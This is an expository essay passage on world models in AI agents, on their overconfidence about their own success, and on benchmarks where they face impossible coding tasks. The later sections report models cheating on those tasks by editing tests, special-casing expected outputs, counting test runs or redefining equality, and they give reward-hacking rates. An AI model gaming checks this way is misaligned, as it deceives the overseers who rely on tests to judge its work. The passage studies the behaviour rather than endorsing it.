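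An agent needs more causal knowledge to cope with changing surroundings than to pursue varied goals. For example, a machine might know that the thermometer and the room warm up together without knowing which causes which. That would be enough for it to pursue any sequence of goals in an ordinary room, but not if somebody put ice on the thermometer.

Richens and colleagues use "world model" to mean only a set of approximately correct probabilities for what each action will lead to. The phrase can make their results sound stronger than they are because, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, researchers also use it for other things, including video generators and learned simulators.

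### Extensions in 2026

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proved that the theorem also holds for agents that sometimes choose at random, as long as they do more than half as well as possible. Their choices still reveal a model, though a less accurate one than a deterministic agent's choices would reveal for goals of the same length. He also extended the result to agents that can't see the whole state, and showed that it holds for agents competent at far fewer goals.

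*World Models in Pieces* (2026) identifies a limit on what can be recovered about the world from an agent's policy. Real agents are usually close to perfect only at a few crucial points, and elsewhere the same policy may be compatible with several different worlds. For example, the policy of a delivery robot that must pass through one narrow doorway may reveal much about the doorway but little about the rest of the building.

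Other work deals more directly with what happens inside an agent. In *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), the tasks amount to bets on what will follow from an action. An agent that does well on average must have a memory that distinguishes between situations in which it should bet differently. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) also examines what an agent has to keep from its history, rather than what we can infer from its choices. These results are better evidence of an internal expectation than being able to recover a model from a policy, because they rule out some agents whose memories ignore the differences that matter. They still don't require the agent to represent those differences in a form we would recognise as a belief.

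### Predicting their own success

Most agents that companies now sell are language models that can use tools for tasks such as running code or searching files. Researchers can ask these agents how likely they are to succeed.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could do from those they couldn't.

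They then offered the models contracts for similar tasks. A model earned 1 dollar if it accepted a contract and succeeded, lost 1 dollar if it failed, and got nothing if it declined. If a model succeeds with probability p, accepting earns it p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars on average, so accepting is better than declining when p is above one half. Each model received nine contracts in a row and saw the results of its earlier attempts. The researchers had chosen the tasks so that each model could do about half of them.

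GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts and made roughly no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. Its stated confidence fell much less than its acceptance rate, which Barkan and colleagues attribute to risk aversion. They found that all the models decided approximately rationally given their own inflated estimates. This standard is easier to meet than it sounds, because the researchers estimated each model's attitude to risk from its decisions. But a model's stated probabilities strongly predicted which contracts it would accept.

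Experience during a longer task did not reliably help models predict whether they would succeed. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked models repairing real software to estimate their chance of success again after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, studied 100 harder software tasks. They had a separate copy of each model estimate the chance of success before the work, at several points during it and after it. The averages were far from the actual rates:

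| Model | Actual success | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Estimate three quarters of the way through | Estimate after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% |

The copies' estimates fell during the work, but by about as much for attempts that later succeeded as for those that failed, so the copies became little better at spotting failure. Asking them to look for bugs in the finished work reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this only lowered all the estimates, while for the other two models it may also have helped distinguish good work from bad.

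Estimates made before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than ordinary estimates made afterwards, although the differences were small enough to be due to chance. In one case, a copy that had seen only the task estimated a 45 per cent chance of success, because the solution depended on a name that would be hard to find. Another copy estimated 82 per cent after seeing code that looked plausible but was wrong.

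Newer models may still have this problem. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol to judge agents' progress on computer tasks. The model identified the aim of each step almost as well as people did (97.0 per cent against 98.4), but was much worse at judging whether the aim was feasible. It became more optimistic when it reasoned more, answering "not feasible" in 9.7 per cent of cases without reasoning first and in only 5.1 per cent when it reasoned as much as possible.

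An agent's estimate of success corresponds to p₁, the probability of success if it acts, but its reason to act depends on p₁ − p₀, how much acting raises that probability. The two are nearly equal for a software bug, which won't repair itself. They can differ a great deal for a single step within a task, because the agent may be heading for success or failure whatever it does next. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) proposes that an agent's confidence at each step should track whether the whole attempt will succeed, since many different steps may be acceptable. To find out whether an agent thinks a particular step will help, researchers would also have to ask it how likely success would be without that step.

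### Tasks that cannot be done as specified

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, gave language models ordinary programming tasks after altering the automatic tests to contradict the written descriptions. If the correct answer was 2, for example, a test might require 3. In one version they changed a single test, and in another they added a second test that contradicted the first. They told the models to follow the description and not to change the tests, so a model could pass only by cheating.

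GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the large software tasks with one altered test, and 54 per cent of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9 per cent of the shorter tasks with one altered test. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected a test and returned the expected answer, or that counted the test's runs and returned a different answer on the second. Another method was to redefine what it means for two values to be equal.

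The models could not pass the tests while following the description, but they could pass by cheating, and these tricks worked. A model that cheats is therefore attempting something possible, unlike the man who turns the key although he is sure that his car won't start.

Small changes in the instructions greatly changed how often models cheated. On the shorter tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 92 per cent of cases under one of the looser prompts. The rate fell to 1 per cent when Zhong and colleagues told it to stop and explain the problem if a test was flawed.

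Agents must also be able to stop. In the main experiments, they had to continue for a fixed number of turns and learned each time which tests had failed. When the researchers let agents end the task by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on the large tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54 to 9 per cent. The rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49 to 12 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. GPT-5 could evidently recognise many of these conflicts, so a belief that an honest solution would work probably did not cause its earlier cheating.

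Later models still cheat on impossible tasks, though less often. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5 per cent of impossible coding problems without a warning and on 20 per cent with one. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45 per cent without a warning and on 37.5 per cent with one.

### Belief, a small chance or habit

The contract experiment is the best evidence that these agents act on something like a belief in success. When failure cost a dollar, the models' estimates of their chance of success closely predicted whether they accepted the work. A model might still write down one probability and choose by some other process.

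Most software tasks don't test this, because a failed attempt carries no penalty unless the agent's instructions set one. If c is zero in the inequality for the ring, any improvement in the chance of success is reason enough to act, so an agent that gave itself a 17 per cent chance would still have good reason to keep working. Persistence alone therefore doesn't show that an agent expects to succeed, or even that it has estimated its chances.

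Trained habit probably explains much of the behaviour on impossible tasks. Changing the prompt did not significantly affect how well the models did on the original, honest tasks, but it changed how often GPT-5 cheated from almost always to almost never. The wording more likely changed GPT-5's aim than its prediction of which code would pass. A habit of getting tests to pass may come from training that rewarded passing, much as the heater's learner came to value low heat without predicting a warm room. Such a habit can exist alongside real predictions, since redefining equality so that a test passes seems to require some grasp of how the test works.

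Researchers could distinguish these explanations better with tasks that the agent cannot complete. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) describes how to create such tasks by removing a capability the task requires, then recording whether the agent notices and stops. An agent that correctly reports that the capability is missing, but carries on as before even when each further step carries a penalty, would be acting from habit rather than from a belief that its means will work.
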